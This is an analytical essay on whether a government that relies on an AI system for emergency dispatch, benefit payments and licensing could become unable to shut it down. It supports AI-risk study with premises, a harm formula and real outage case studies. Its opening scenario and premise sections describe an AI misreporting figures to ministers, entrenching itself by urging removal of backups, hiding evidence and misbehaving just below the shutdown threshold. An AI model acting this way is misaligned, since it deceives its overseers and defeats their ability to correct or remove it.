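# AI-run essential services as leverage against shutdown

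## The argument that an AI administration could be too costly to switch off

An AI administration is a set of AI systems that carry out the daily work of government agencies, including decisions that officials used to make. Several writers on AI risk argue that a government could come to rely on such systems so heavily that switching them off would do too much harm to be justified, even if the off switch worked and the government had learned that the systems were working against the public.

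Suppose one AI administration pays a country's pensions and unemployment benefits, answers emergency calls, dispatches ambulances, and licenses drivers, doctors and builders. It does all this well. Then auditors find that for months it has steered public contracts towards firms that supply its own computing power, and has given ministers false figures to hide this. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that differ from those of the people it should serve. Ministers can order a shutdown, which would end the system's operation in all its functions, and engineers are ready to carry out the order. But pensions are due in a few days, the clerks who knew how to send them have retired, and people will need emergency help that same night.

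Dependence means that a service would get worse or stop if the government removed the AI. It is common and comes in degrees. A licensing office that would need two extra weeks per permit without its AI depends on it, but the delay would not be deadly. The ministers' system is indispensable, because its absence would cause serious harm before any substitute could take over. That may give it leverage, the ability to get concessions or tolerance because the other side would lose by breaking off. This leverage can work without an ultimatum, as when the ministers decide only to monitor the system and leave it running.

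### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI administration runs services whose loss does grave harm quickly.
2. No substitute can take over in time to prevent that harm.
3. The government cannot separate the services from one another, so it must stop all of them or none.
4. Stopping the AI therefore costs the government more than tolerating it.
5. Both the government and the AI know this.

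The government's threat of shutdown is therefore not credible, meaning that the government would have no reason to carry it out when the time came.

The argument works only if premises 1 and 2 both hold for the same service. Ambulance dispatch is urgent, but ministers can stop the AI immediately if trained dispatchers are ready to take over. An AI that issues building permits may have no substitute for months, but the delay would leave builders angry and short of money without endangering their lives.

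The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to. Without it, the ministers could take the licences away from the AI at once, look for retired clerks to send the pensions, and leave the ambulances for last. The system's leverage would then come only from services that still met the first two premises, and would shrink as each substitute became ready. The Thursday scenario stipulates that one system does three quite different jobs and that nobody can separate them, but a real government would be in that position only if its services had been built that way.

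Premise 4 doesn't follow from the first three premises, which establish how much harm stopping the AI would do but not how much the AI would do if it kept running. Let C be the harm from a shutdown, H the harm the AI would do if it kept running, and p the probability the ministers assign to the evidence against it being right. If they compare expected harms, they should stop the AI when pH is greater than C. If the misconduct amounts to corrupt contracts, a week without ambulances is worse, and premise 4 holds. If the ministers believed that the system was preparing to kill a large part of the population, H would be far greater than C, and they would stop it and accept the deaths that followed. The argument is therefore strongest in a middle range, where the misconduct is bad enough to make the government want the AI gone but too mild to justify the harm of a shutdown.

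Uncertainty about the harm an AI will cause widens the range of harm that people would tolerate rather than shut it down. The harm from a shutdown (C) is nearly certain and immediate, while the harm from the AI (H) is disputed and lies mostly in the future. If the probability of the AI causing that harm (p) is 0.1, H must be more than ten times C before a shutdown is worthwhile. A misaligned AI that halved p by obscuring the evidence against it would therefore protect itself as well as one that doubled C.

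Premise 5 turns a cost into leverage. A system with no grasp of the ministers' difficulty might survive on their reluctance, but it could not plan around it. One that understood the position could keep misbehaving up to the point where pH reached C and stop just short. (The game theory of threats, with its bluffs and prior commitments, complicates this picture.)

The first two premises can come true by drift or by design. In drift, an agency closes its counters, leaves retiring staff unreplaced and lets the licence for its old software lapse, each time for a reason that looks sensible in that year's budget. Writers on AI risk call the society-wide version of this process gradual disempowerment. Design, or entrenchment, means that the AI creates the dependence itself in order to be hard to remove, for example by advising the agency to scrap its paper backup. Ministers face the same difficulty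 in shutting the system down either way, but an inquiry into drift would look at human budget decisions, while an inquiry into entrenchment would have to look at the advice behind them.

### From Butler to the present

The argument predates the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". The letter called for the destruction of every machine. Butler expected the objection that this was impossible, and answered that the impossibility would prove that "the mischief is already done". It is hard to tell how far he was joking. Taken literally, his inference is too broad, since it also covers the plough, which people could not do without but which has no aims of its own. Dependence on a machine gives it leverage only if it has such aims.

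Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in a treatise he attributes to a scholar of his invented country. The scholar imagines that all machines vanish at once, along with all knowledge of mechanics, leaving humanity naked as if on a desert island. He concludes that "we should become extinct in six weeks", apart from a few stragglers who within a year or two would be "worse than monkeys". Because the thought experiment removes both the machines and the means of ever rebuilding them, premise 2 is true by stipulation.

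The scholar thinks destroying every machine would be fatal, so he urges his countrymen to destroy as many as they can dispense with, and to do it soon, because rebellion will only get more painful with delay. In the novel they follow his advice, scrapping the inventions of the preceding 271 years and keeping the older ones. The first full statement of the argument therefore included an objection to premise 3. Butler also allowed for both drift and design in the spread of machinery. His scholar calls it the machines' own art ("they serve that they may rule") but also blames it on human love of comfort.

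The best-known modern version of this argument comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine in 2000. He had found it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. In his account, people gradually come to rely on the machines, rather than knowingly handing over power or having it seized. They let machines decide because the results are better. In time the decisions that keep society running grow too complex for any human to make intelligently, and by then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

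Butler only stipulated that no substitute exists, whereas this argument gives a reason. Staff and paper would not help because the work has become too complex for people to understand. As it stands, the claim is doubtful for the services in the Thursday scenario. States once paid pensions and licensed doctors with pen and ink, and the work is laborious, but people can understand it. The claim would be stronger if a government let its rules become complex enough to need the AI, for instance with a benefit that changed every week according to each household's income, bills and health. Clerks could not take that over at short notice, though a minister could still order them to pay everyone last week's amount.

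Recent authors treat dependence as one of several obstacles to shutdown. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article on whether states have a duty to regulate AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) ask why people could not just unplug a dangerous system. Most of their answers depend on what the AI does. It might resist deactivation, spread copies of itself across the internet, or hide its abilities until too late. But they also write that where AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, shutting it down may itself cause harm on the scale of civilisational disruption. They make this point in one sentence and do not estimate the harm.

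In a footnote, the same article discusses California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to build in a means of full shutdown and, when using it, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently saw that a shutdown could cause harm even if the switch worked. Druzin and colleagues also note that the European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. If an ambulance service depended on such a system, pressing the button could still leave patients without an ambulance.

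*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. One is societal dependence and public support, which Barnett rates "difficult" to reverse, the middle grade of three. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible. Unlike the Thursday scenario, the paper is about governments' ability to stop the training of more dangerous systems, and the regime it describes would let existing ones keep running as long as they were not catastrophically dangerous themselves. A country could adopt that regime without interrupting pension payments. Dependence should be a much greater obstacle when the government wants to stop the system that sends those payments.

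Sienicki and Sienicki give the clearest current statement of this argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They argue that switching a machine off is a good safeguard when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence on the machine undermines the last condition. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

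Sienicki and Sienicki break the practical ability to intervene into six factors. The first four are whether people can locate the harmful process, observe what it does, and isolate or interrupt it, and whether someone has effective authority to act. The other two, which correspond closely to premises 1 and 2, are how far important functions depend on the system and whether independent fallback capacity exists. A fallback is a prepared substitute, such as trained staff, paper procedures, simple software or another AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on these factors and do not treat the outcome as inevitable, because fallbacks, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions can all make interruption less disruptive. Their argument is conditional, and how much it should worry anyone depends on how many of its conditions governments have met.

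### How much governments had handed over by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions by themselves. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes "autonomous execution and decision-making", which is close to the definition of an AI administration. The government will introduce the systems in phases and assess them continuously. It will also judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopt them. Officials judged this way have little reason to spend money on a fallback, so the plan creates at least one condition for drift.

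By the end of the year it was still mostly a plan. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch its strategic track, as the news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October the emirate of Dubai started its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The federal cabinet approved its agentic AI strategy only in the last week of November, along with a common platform through which ministries will get their models. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners, as Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The strategy includes training for 80,000 federal employees. Mira, an AI assistant for government services,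 becomes available in March 2027.

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 federal agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only about half of them, 1,818, had reached a pilot or deployment (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). FedScoop found that most uses were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases. NASA's count rose about 2,260 percent to 425, which probably reflects changes in both its reporting and its use of AI.

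The growth rate is less certain than the headlines suggest. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies and puts the rise at 69 percent, while the other reports put it at 105 percent. Agencies report their own uses, and some offices are unsure what to include. More important for the argument, a count of uses cannot measure dependence. A chatbot that answers questions about park opening hours and a system that released every pension in the country would each count as one entry.

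Health insurance is the nearest American case to the scenario's benefit payments. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how private insurers use algorithms to approve and deny coverage for people on Medicare, the public scheme that mainly serves older Americans. In December 2025 the agency that runs Medicare rolled out a programme that rewards vendors for using AI to reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. These decisions are consequential, but several insurers and vendors make them, each with its own software, so the government could drop one without stopping the rest. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already governed "with" AI and will not be fully governed by it any time soon. They wrote that four months before the Emirati announcement, and nothing in the Emirates' progress since then contradicts it.

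Other examples are weaker than they first appear. Albania has a virtual "minister" called Diella, but one IT specialist quoted in Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026) dismissed it as "just a chatbot". Estonia often pays benefits such as parental support before anyone applies, but a good register of births and a fixed rule could do that without a model deciding anything. The US General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, fits the drift story better. It cut nearly 40 percent of its staff from October 2024 and then announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, roughly 500 full-time jobs. If the automation fails, many of the people who knew the work will have gone. However, ambulances can run without a procurement office, so premise 1 does not hold there.

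The situation in late 2026 is therefore far from the Thursday scenario. The Emirates have a target and a list of suppliers, and half of the American uses had not reached the pilot stage. None of these accounts describes a single AI system that pays benefits, dispatches ambulances and issues licences, or a government that tried and failed to remove an AI from an essential service. The American figures cover federal agencies. States, counties and cities handle emergency calls and most licences in the United States, so the inventory would miss much of the automation that matters most for premise 1.

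## What makes a public service impossible to go without

Premise 1 of the argument depends on the time to harm, which is how long a service can be interrupted before serious harm begins. Premise 2 depends on the time to replace, which is how long it takes to restore an acceptable service without the AI. An AI system is indispensable when the time to replace is longer than the time to harm.

Emergency planners already use something close to time to harm. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires US federal agencies to set a "maximum tolerable downtime" for every essential function, which is the longest the function can be disrupted before the agency's mission suffers unacceptably. The international standard ISO 22301, as quoted in Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A*, instead uses the time it takes for the adverse effects of losing a service to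 become unacceptable. This is closer to time to harm, because an agency's mission can suffer for weeks before anyone outside the agency is harmed.

Under the same standard, planners set a minimum level of service for the duration of a disruption. Time to replace should also be measured against such a minimum, because what counts as acceptable service is a choice. An ambulance service that accepts 20-minute response times for a month can have a substitute running much sooner than one that insists on eight minutes.

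### The cost of an interruption

With these two durations, the harm from switching off one service is:

**cost of interruption = harm per day × (time to replace − time to harm)**

If a substitute is ready before harm begins, losing the service causes no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the consequences of an infrastructure failure depend on which functions stop, for how long, and what alternatives exist.

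Suppose one AI system runs emergency dispatch, benefit payments and licensing, and ministers switch it off completely. The figures below are made up to show the method, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

| Service | Time to harm | Time to replace | Harm per day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | none | 3 days | 10 | 30 |
| Payments | 2 days | 7 days | 5 | 25 |
| Licensing | 30 days | 50 days | 0.25 | 5 |
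| Total | | | | 60 |

The total of 60 is C, the harm from a shutdown, which ministers have to weigh against the harm of leaving the AI running. Adding up the harms assumes that losing one service does not make the loss of another worse, which would be wrong for services that fail together.

Licensing takes by far the longest to replace but contributes the least to the total loss. A minister who ranked the services by how hard they were to rebuild would put licensing first and so spend the preparation budget badly. Getting a substitute ready one day sooner saves 10 units in dispatch, 5 in payments and a quarter of a unit in licensing. Payments do not need an instant replacement, because a substitute ready by the end of day two cuts the loss from 25 units to zero.

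The system is indispensable to all three services under the definition, because in each one harm begins before the substitute arrives. But the term covers both 30 units of harm over three days and 5 units over 20 days, which are very different problems. The amount of harm is a better guide to how much leverage the AI could have.

The two durations also help distinguish indispensable systems from those that are only useful, important or expensive to replace. A chatbot that answers questions about parking permits is useful, but without it people would just wait longer on the telephone. Testing drinking water is important, but an AI that reads the test results is not indispensable if a chemist can read them the same afternoon. A new tax system may cost billions and take years to build, but if the old one still works, the time to replace the new one is only the time it takes to switch back. Cheap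 things can also be indispensable. A list of claimants' bank details costs almost nothing to copy, but an agency that has lost its only copy cannot pay them.

### Emergency response

An interruption to emergency response causes harm almost immediately. If the dispatch system stops, nobody takes the call, finds the address, works out which patient is sickest or sends a crew. People who have stopped breathing or are bleeding heavily suffer first, because a few minutes can decide the outcome.

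The crude substitute is manual call-taking, in which people answer telephones, write each address on a card and radio the nearest crew. They would be slower than the AI and would sometimes send the wrong crew, but this would be far better than no answer. They could start within hours if the service had kept enough staff who still knew the work. The fictional figure of 10 units of harm a day applies to three days with no dispatch at all, for a total of 30. If improvised call-taking prevented half the harm from the first evening onward, the total would fall to little more than 15.

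On 18 September 2025, an outage at the mobile company Optus cut access to Triple Zero, Australia's national emergency number, in four states and territories for about 14 hours. AI played no part in it. A Senate committee reported on the outage in September 2026, after an inquiry of almost 11 months. According to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, the outage may have affected 605 emergency calls, of which 455 appear never to have connected. Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, which coroners are still investigating.

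Kerry Schott's review of the outage, commissioned by Optus, found at least ten mistakes. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, published a detailed account of her findings. Shortly after midnight, engineers preparing for a firewall upgrade locked a network gateway without first diverting its traffic. An alert followed within minutes, and Optus's contractor Nokia attributed it to the planned work. Between 10:13am and 2:11pm, five customers told Optus they could not reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service raised the alarm at 1:31pm. At 2:20pm it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned minutes later.

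The repair took minutes, but noticing the fault took more than 13 hours, so time to replace has to include the time people need to realise a service has failed and decide what to do. A deliberate shutdown should shorten that time, because ministers would know exactly when the AI was going to stop and could have staff ready to take calls. It would be worse in another way, because an Optus customer could borrow a phone on another network, but changing phones wouldn't help any caller if dispatch itself stopped.

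Optus's callers were also supposed to have a fallback. When a phone cannot reach its own network, it should connect an emergency call through any other network in range. Of the 150 calls that got through, only 66 used a rival network, while the other 84 went by another route within Optus. Schott's review pointed to a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks elsewhere. Optus had cut it to 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 at other Australian carriers, because a fault stopped some Google phones from reconnecting after a failed emergency call. The change seems to have made the switch to rival networks less likely to work. Many callers heard 40 to 60 seconds of silence during the switch, and Schott wrote that in an emergency "people are unlikely to hang on for this length of time", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero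 outage*.

An earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, left 2,145 people without access to the emergency service, and the company failed to make 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call, according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2025-26*. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties. Less than two years later, in the 2025 outage, its fallback failed most of the callers who needed it. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken the company to court over that outage, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to connect and carry emergency calls. An estimate of how long a service would take to replace should give little weight to a substitute that exists in the rules but has never carried real callers.

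Harm per day is also hard to estimate, even afterwards. A nationwide outage at Telstra, another Australian carrier, blocked more than 600 emergency calls in 2026, and The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week* reports that nobody linked any deaths to it. Whether someone dies because of a blocked call depends on who was calling and why, so the figure in the formula has to be an average over many possible days. Early information can also be badly wrong. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, a deputy secretary at the communications department, says Optus first told the department that its outage had affected up to 10 calls. The department learned the true scale a day later. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but the count later fell to two. Ministers deciding whether to shut down an AI would have estimates this unreliable or worse, because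 they would have to make them in advance.

### Payments

A benefits system works out what each person is due and sends the money, and a shutdown would interrupt both. Most recipients can manage for a few days after a missed payment. People without savings run out of money first, and soon they cannot pay rent or buy food.

The crude substitute is to send the last payment file again, so everybody gets what they got last time. Public employers have done much the same with wages after losing their payroll systems. After a cyberattack in September 2023, Bermuda's government calculated the pay of weekly staff from old bank records for four weeks running. The money kept arriving, but some people got too little and others too much, and the government then withheld wages to recover the excess, according to the Royal Gazette's *Cyberattack still affects some public servant salary payments*. After hackers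 disabled the payroll supplier Kronos, employers including the city of Cleveland estimated their workers' hours, in some cases by repeating earlier paychecks. NPR's *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* reports that this left some people short, especially those who had worked overtime.

Costa Rica is a larger example of the same thing. In April 2022 an attack on its finance ministry disabled the system that paid 88,000 education staff. The attack affected the pay of at least 12,000 of them because officials had trouble entering new teachers, new lessons and additional payments (The Tico Times, *Conti Group hacking affects Costa Rican teachers*, 2022). The ministry switched to manual payrolls. Overpayments that year rose by 3,874 million colones, or 92 percent (Ministry of Public Education, *Informe de Gestion DR 2022*, 2025). Auditors at the foreign trade ministry, whose payroll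 had run on the same system, found that the ministry had been able to recover its overpayments (COMEX, 2023).

In each case most of the money went out, and the errors fell on people whose circumstances had changed since the last good file. Reusing that file therefore works well at first but becomes less accurate every week. If one claimant in a hundred has a change of circumstances each week, the file is wrong for about 1 percent of people after a week and 8 percent after two months. Pensions suit the method best because they change little. When an outage hit the Alaska Division of Retirement and Benefits, existing pensions continued without a pause, while staff lost about a week of work on new retirements.

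These are mostly wage cases, and the method works less well for benefits because overpayments are harder to recover. An employer can deduct an overpayment from next month's salary, but a claimant who has spent the extra money on food may have nothing to give back. A government that repeated its benefit payments should therefore probably plan to write off some of the errors. It should also consider that the misaligned AI may have added false claimants to the file, in which case repeating the file would keep paying them.

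### Licensing

When licensing stops, existing licences stay valid until they expire, so for some weeks the losses fall mainly on new applicants, such as a nurse who cannot start a job or a builder whose crew stands idle. The losses spread to current licence holders as their licences run out.

Much of that later harm comes from expiry dates, which governments can change. Many governments extended expiring licences by decree in 2020, when the pandemic closed licensing offices. The Alaskan agency did something similar on a small scale when it promised to extend the enrolment deadlines disrupted by its outage. In the fictional example, harm from the loss of licensing begins after 30 days and a substitute is ready after 50. If all the harm came from expired licences, a decree extending each licence by 20 days would reduce that harm from 5 to zero.

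A decree extending existing licences doesn't help new applicants, and it also extends licences that ought to lapse, such as that of a driver who is losing his sight. Suspension is the only part of licensing that can be as urgent as sending an ambulance, for example when a surgeon has started operating drunk. Such cases are few, so a small panel of officials could decide them by hand from the first day of a shutdown.

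Premise 1 therefore holds immediately for emergency response, within days for payments, and only for small parts of licensing. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks for all three, because a crude substitute can usually start well before an acceptable one is ready. Shutting down the AI would then leave ministers with a bad service rather than none, which makes the choice less frightening.

### Two hard cases for the definition

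Some public services, such as tax collection, can stop for a week without harm but would be ruinous to lose for a year. A government that collected no taxes for a week could borrow to cover the gap, but after a year it might be unable to pay its nurses or soldiers. To judge whether an AI that collects taxes is indispensable, someone must estimate how long it would take to replace. If harm would begin after 30 days, the government could do without an AI that clerks and older software can replace in 20 days, but not one that takes a year to replace.

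The simple formula also understates the total harm from losing such a service for a long time, because it assumes that each day of harm is as bad as the last. Suppose instead that daily harm starts from zero on day 30 and grows by 0.01 units every day. If a substitute arrives on day 50, harm has grown for 20 days and totals 0.01 × 20² ÷ 2, or 2 units. If it arrives on day 390, the harmful period is 18 times as long and the total is 648 units, which is 324 times as high. The danger with slow services is therefore a long delay in replacing them. After it switches the AI off, the government does at least have the full period before harm starts in which to build a substitute.

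Existing emergency plans could mislead ministers about which services need a substitute. FEMA's directive classes functions that can wait until after an emergency as nonessential. It requires agencies to resume essential ones within 12 hours of activating their plans, and to sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations return. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) adds that even some essential functions may be able to wait several days. These rules make sense after a flood, because the old system will come back. If ministers remove an AI because it is misaligned, it will not return, so every function on the "nonessential" list will eventually need a substitute. Moving work to an alternate site will not help if that site runs the same AI.

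The second hard case is a substitute that works for most people but fails the most vulnerable. If a repeated file reached 90 percent of claimants in the payments example, the missing tenth would include people who had just lost a job or a spouse, and many would have no savings. If that tenth bore half of the 5 units of daily harm, 2.5 units a day would remain, five times the 0.5 units that would remain if harm were spread evenly across claimants.

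An average time to harm hides the same problem. A pensioner with money in the bank may easily get through a two-day outage, while a mother who buys milk with each day's balance may not. A more accurate calculation estimates both durations for each group and adds up the harm. FEMA's circular supports this approach because it treats equal access for disabled people as a duty that continues during a disruption. A telephone line that deaf people could not use would therefore not be an acceptable substitute, however well it served everyone else.

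Counting by group makes the AI look harder to do without, since a few people may still need it long after most could manage without it. But it also narrows the remaining task, because a ministry that knew which claimants the repeated file had missed could pay them in cash through local offices well before it rebuilt payments for the whole country.

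## Shared identity and payment systems that tie services together

Premise 3 of the argument is that the government cannot separate its services, so it must stop all of them or none. A clinic has little direct need of a tax office or a licensing desk, but a shared layer usually ties them together. This is a common system, such as digital identity or payments, that many separate services need to work. Ministers can remove an AI from the licensing desk without affecting patients, but if the same AI runs the login that the desk shares with the clinic, removing it stops both services.

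### How one failure can stop three offices

A digital identity system lets one computer check who is using another. Estonia's identity card does this with a chip that holds two secret keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, according to the University of Tartu's computer science institute. Each secret key has a matching public key, and a certificate ties that public key to a named person. When a doctor wants to open a patient's record, the records system sends her card a random number. She types her PIN, the chip signs the number with the login key, and the records system checks the signature against the matching public key. It also checks with the issuer that her certificate is still valid. If the issuer has suspended the certificate, the doctor cannot get in, even if the records system is working.

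A payment system moves money between accounts at different banks. To pay refunds, for example, a tax office sends its bank a file of account numbers and amounts. The bank passes the file to a clearing house, which sorts the payments by receiving bank and works out what each bank owes the others. The banks settle those sums, usually through accounts at the central bank, and credit their customers. If the clearing house stops, the refunds don't reach taxpayers, even if the tax office and all the banks are open.

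A data exchange carries queries between government databases. Suppose a licensing clerk needs to confirm that a would-be taxi driver has passed a medical test. Her software sends a request to the health register through the exchange, which confirms that her office may see the result, logs the request and returns the answer. Estonia's exchange, X-Road, connects more than 3,000 services. Without such an exchange, the clerk would have to telephone the register or ask the driver for a paper certificate that the state may no longer print.

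In the small diagram below, an arrow means "needs".

- clinic → identity, data exchange
- tax office → identity, data exchange, payments
- licensing desk → identity, data exchange, payments

If the licensing desk is removed, the other two offices can keep working, but removing the shared identity system stops all three, even though nothing is wrong with the offices themselves. Some dependencies are also stronger than others. Without the payment system, the tax office cannot send refunds, but the licensing desk could issue licences and collect the fees a month later.

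A shared layer also sets a minimum replacement time for every service that depends on it. If the three services in the last section's invented example shared a login system that took ten days to replace, the harm from a shutdown would rise from 60 units to 145, because dispatch and payments would have to wait for the new login system even if their own substitutes were ready. Letting dispatchers work without logging in would bring the total down to 75. Removing one such dependency is often much easier than rebuilding the shared layer.

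### Estonia's identity cards in 2017

On 30 August 2017, a researcher at Masaryk University told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the chips on the country's identity cards. With enough computing power, an attacker could calculate a card's secret key from its public key, then log in or sign as the owner without having the card. *Küberturvalisus 2018* (2018), RIA's annual review, says that nearly 800,000 cards had the flaw. Breaking one could have cost up to $80,000 at Amazon's cloud prices, and RIA knew of no case in which anyone had done it.

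The state had no repair to offer yet, and suspending the cards, the obvious response, would have disrupted health records, tax services, bill payments and the exchange of documents between agencies. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), and for most of them, meeting in person and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable alternative. Mobile-ID, a phone-based identity, did not have the flaw, but only a little over 100,000 people used it and many services did not accept it.

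Officials had not known how much institutions depended on the card. In an exercise earlier that year, they had asked institutions what relied on it, and only one reported any dependency, which was mild. When they asked during the crisis what would happen if the state revoked every card, almost every institution reported problems. One official recalled that the panic started then. If a government asked its agencies today which of them could manage without a particular AI, their answers might understate their dependence in the same way.

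The state kept the cards working for just over nine weeks. On 4 September it closed public access to the certificate directory, which made public keys harder to collect. The prime minister told the public about the flaw the next day. Engineers meanwhile wrote an update that changed how the cards generated their keys. In early October almost 186,000 people, a record, voted online in local elections.

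Critics thought the government had played the danger down. A timeline in the *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, quotes RIA's statement of 5 September that the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards". In October, an official at the police board, which issues the cards, still saw no reason to suspend them, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*.

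On 25 October the update became available, which reduced the harm that suspension would do. On 30 October the researchers published their method, which made an attack more likely. In the terms of premise 4, C fell and p rose, so the comparison now favoured suspending the cards instead of keeping them. In a statement on ID.ee (2017), the government announced on 2 November that the threat had become real and that international cybercrime networks had noticed the flaw. The suspension took effect at midnight on Friday 3 November.

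It covered 740,000 cards according to the review, or 760,000 according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The commonly quoted figure is about 750,000. For the first weekend, the government reserved renewal for about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, including doctors, justice officials and civil registry staff. This was difficult to carry out. Demand had already overloaded the renewal system from 31 October to 2 November, attempts to put some users first in the online queue failed for technical reasons, and people who rarely used their cards online crowded into the police service points.

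Every card was still valid as proof of identity and as a travel document. Patients could still collect digital prescriptions from a pharmacy, and cards issued before 16 October 2014 worked as usual. Other cardholders could no longer use their state-issued cards to log in to their private bank accounts, as LHV's *Important information for ID-card users* (2017) warned the bank's customers. By 6 November people had renewed 120,000 cards, 92,000 of them from their own computers, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*. By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 94 percent of the affected cards in digital use, and the state revoked the rest.

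In a review of its own work, RIA says that the suspension caused no fall in digital use of the card. But the usage figures it cites are from 5 November, a Sunday, so they cannot show how hospitals coped on Monday morning. The health minister had warned of disruption there for weeks. The renewal figures are better evidence that the suspension did little lasting damage.

Estonia was also lucky that the chips already held several cryptographic libraries, so the update could switch to a sound one. RIA concedes that the country would have suffered much more without them. Estonia had also planned ahead by building a way to renew cards remotely, and it could suspend certificates without destroying them, while other countries had to revoke theirs. Even with a layer this central, the government had options besides keeping everything running or shutting everything down. It could delay, disable the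 card's online functions while leaving the rest working, and try to serve the most urgent users first.

### The Daejeon fire in 2025

Many South Korean government services failed together in 2025 because they depended on the same building. On the evening of 26 September, a battery caught fire in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses much of the government's computing. Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out. The Korea Times (2025) reported an initial count of 647 systems offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal. On 9 October the interior minister corrected the total to 709. Officials could count accurately only after restoring the centre's own management system, which had also gone down, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

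The fire destroyed only 96 of the 647 systems in the first count. The other 551 had no direct damage but also stopped, because they were in the same data centre.

A fire in one NIRS building just before the Chuseok holiday took down post office deliveries, mobile identity cards and Government24, the main portal for official services. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* also lists the national booking system for cremations, the state procurement site and a system for managing strategic goods among the failed services. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps instead.

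Engineers began restarting the undamaged systems on 28 September, as The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* reported. Full recovery took 95 days.

| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | about 193 | 27.2% |
| 24 October | 481 | 67.8% |
| 14 November | 696 | 98.2% |
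| 30 December | 709 | 100% |

The government's policy was to first restore the grade 1 and 2 systems, which had the most users (The Asia Business Daily, *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*). By 24 October, engineers had restored 34 of the 40 grade 1 systems but only 212 of the 340 grade 4 systems (The Asia Business Daily, *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes*). By 14 November, every system due to restart in Daejeon was running, and the only ones left to restore were 13 that the government had moved to a centre in Daegu (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*).

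The number of users was a poor guide to how much harm each day of an outage does. Some systems that mattered greatly to the public had a low grade because few people used them, and they were restored late. The interior ministry has since regraded all 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives, according to 한 (2026), *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*. It gave the top grade to 73, including the police emergency line, wildfire monitoring and the resident register. The register belongs in that group because other services depend on it, since few people would miss it for its own sake.

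Most of the delay came from missing backups. None of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers that could take over, according to a lawmaker's figures in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. G-Drive, where officials stored their work files, had no backup at all. Jennings-Trace (2025) reports in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* that the fire destroyed more than 850 terabytes of government data.

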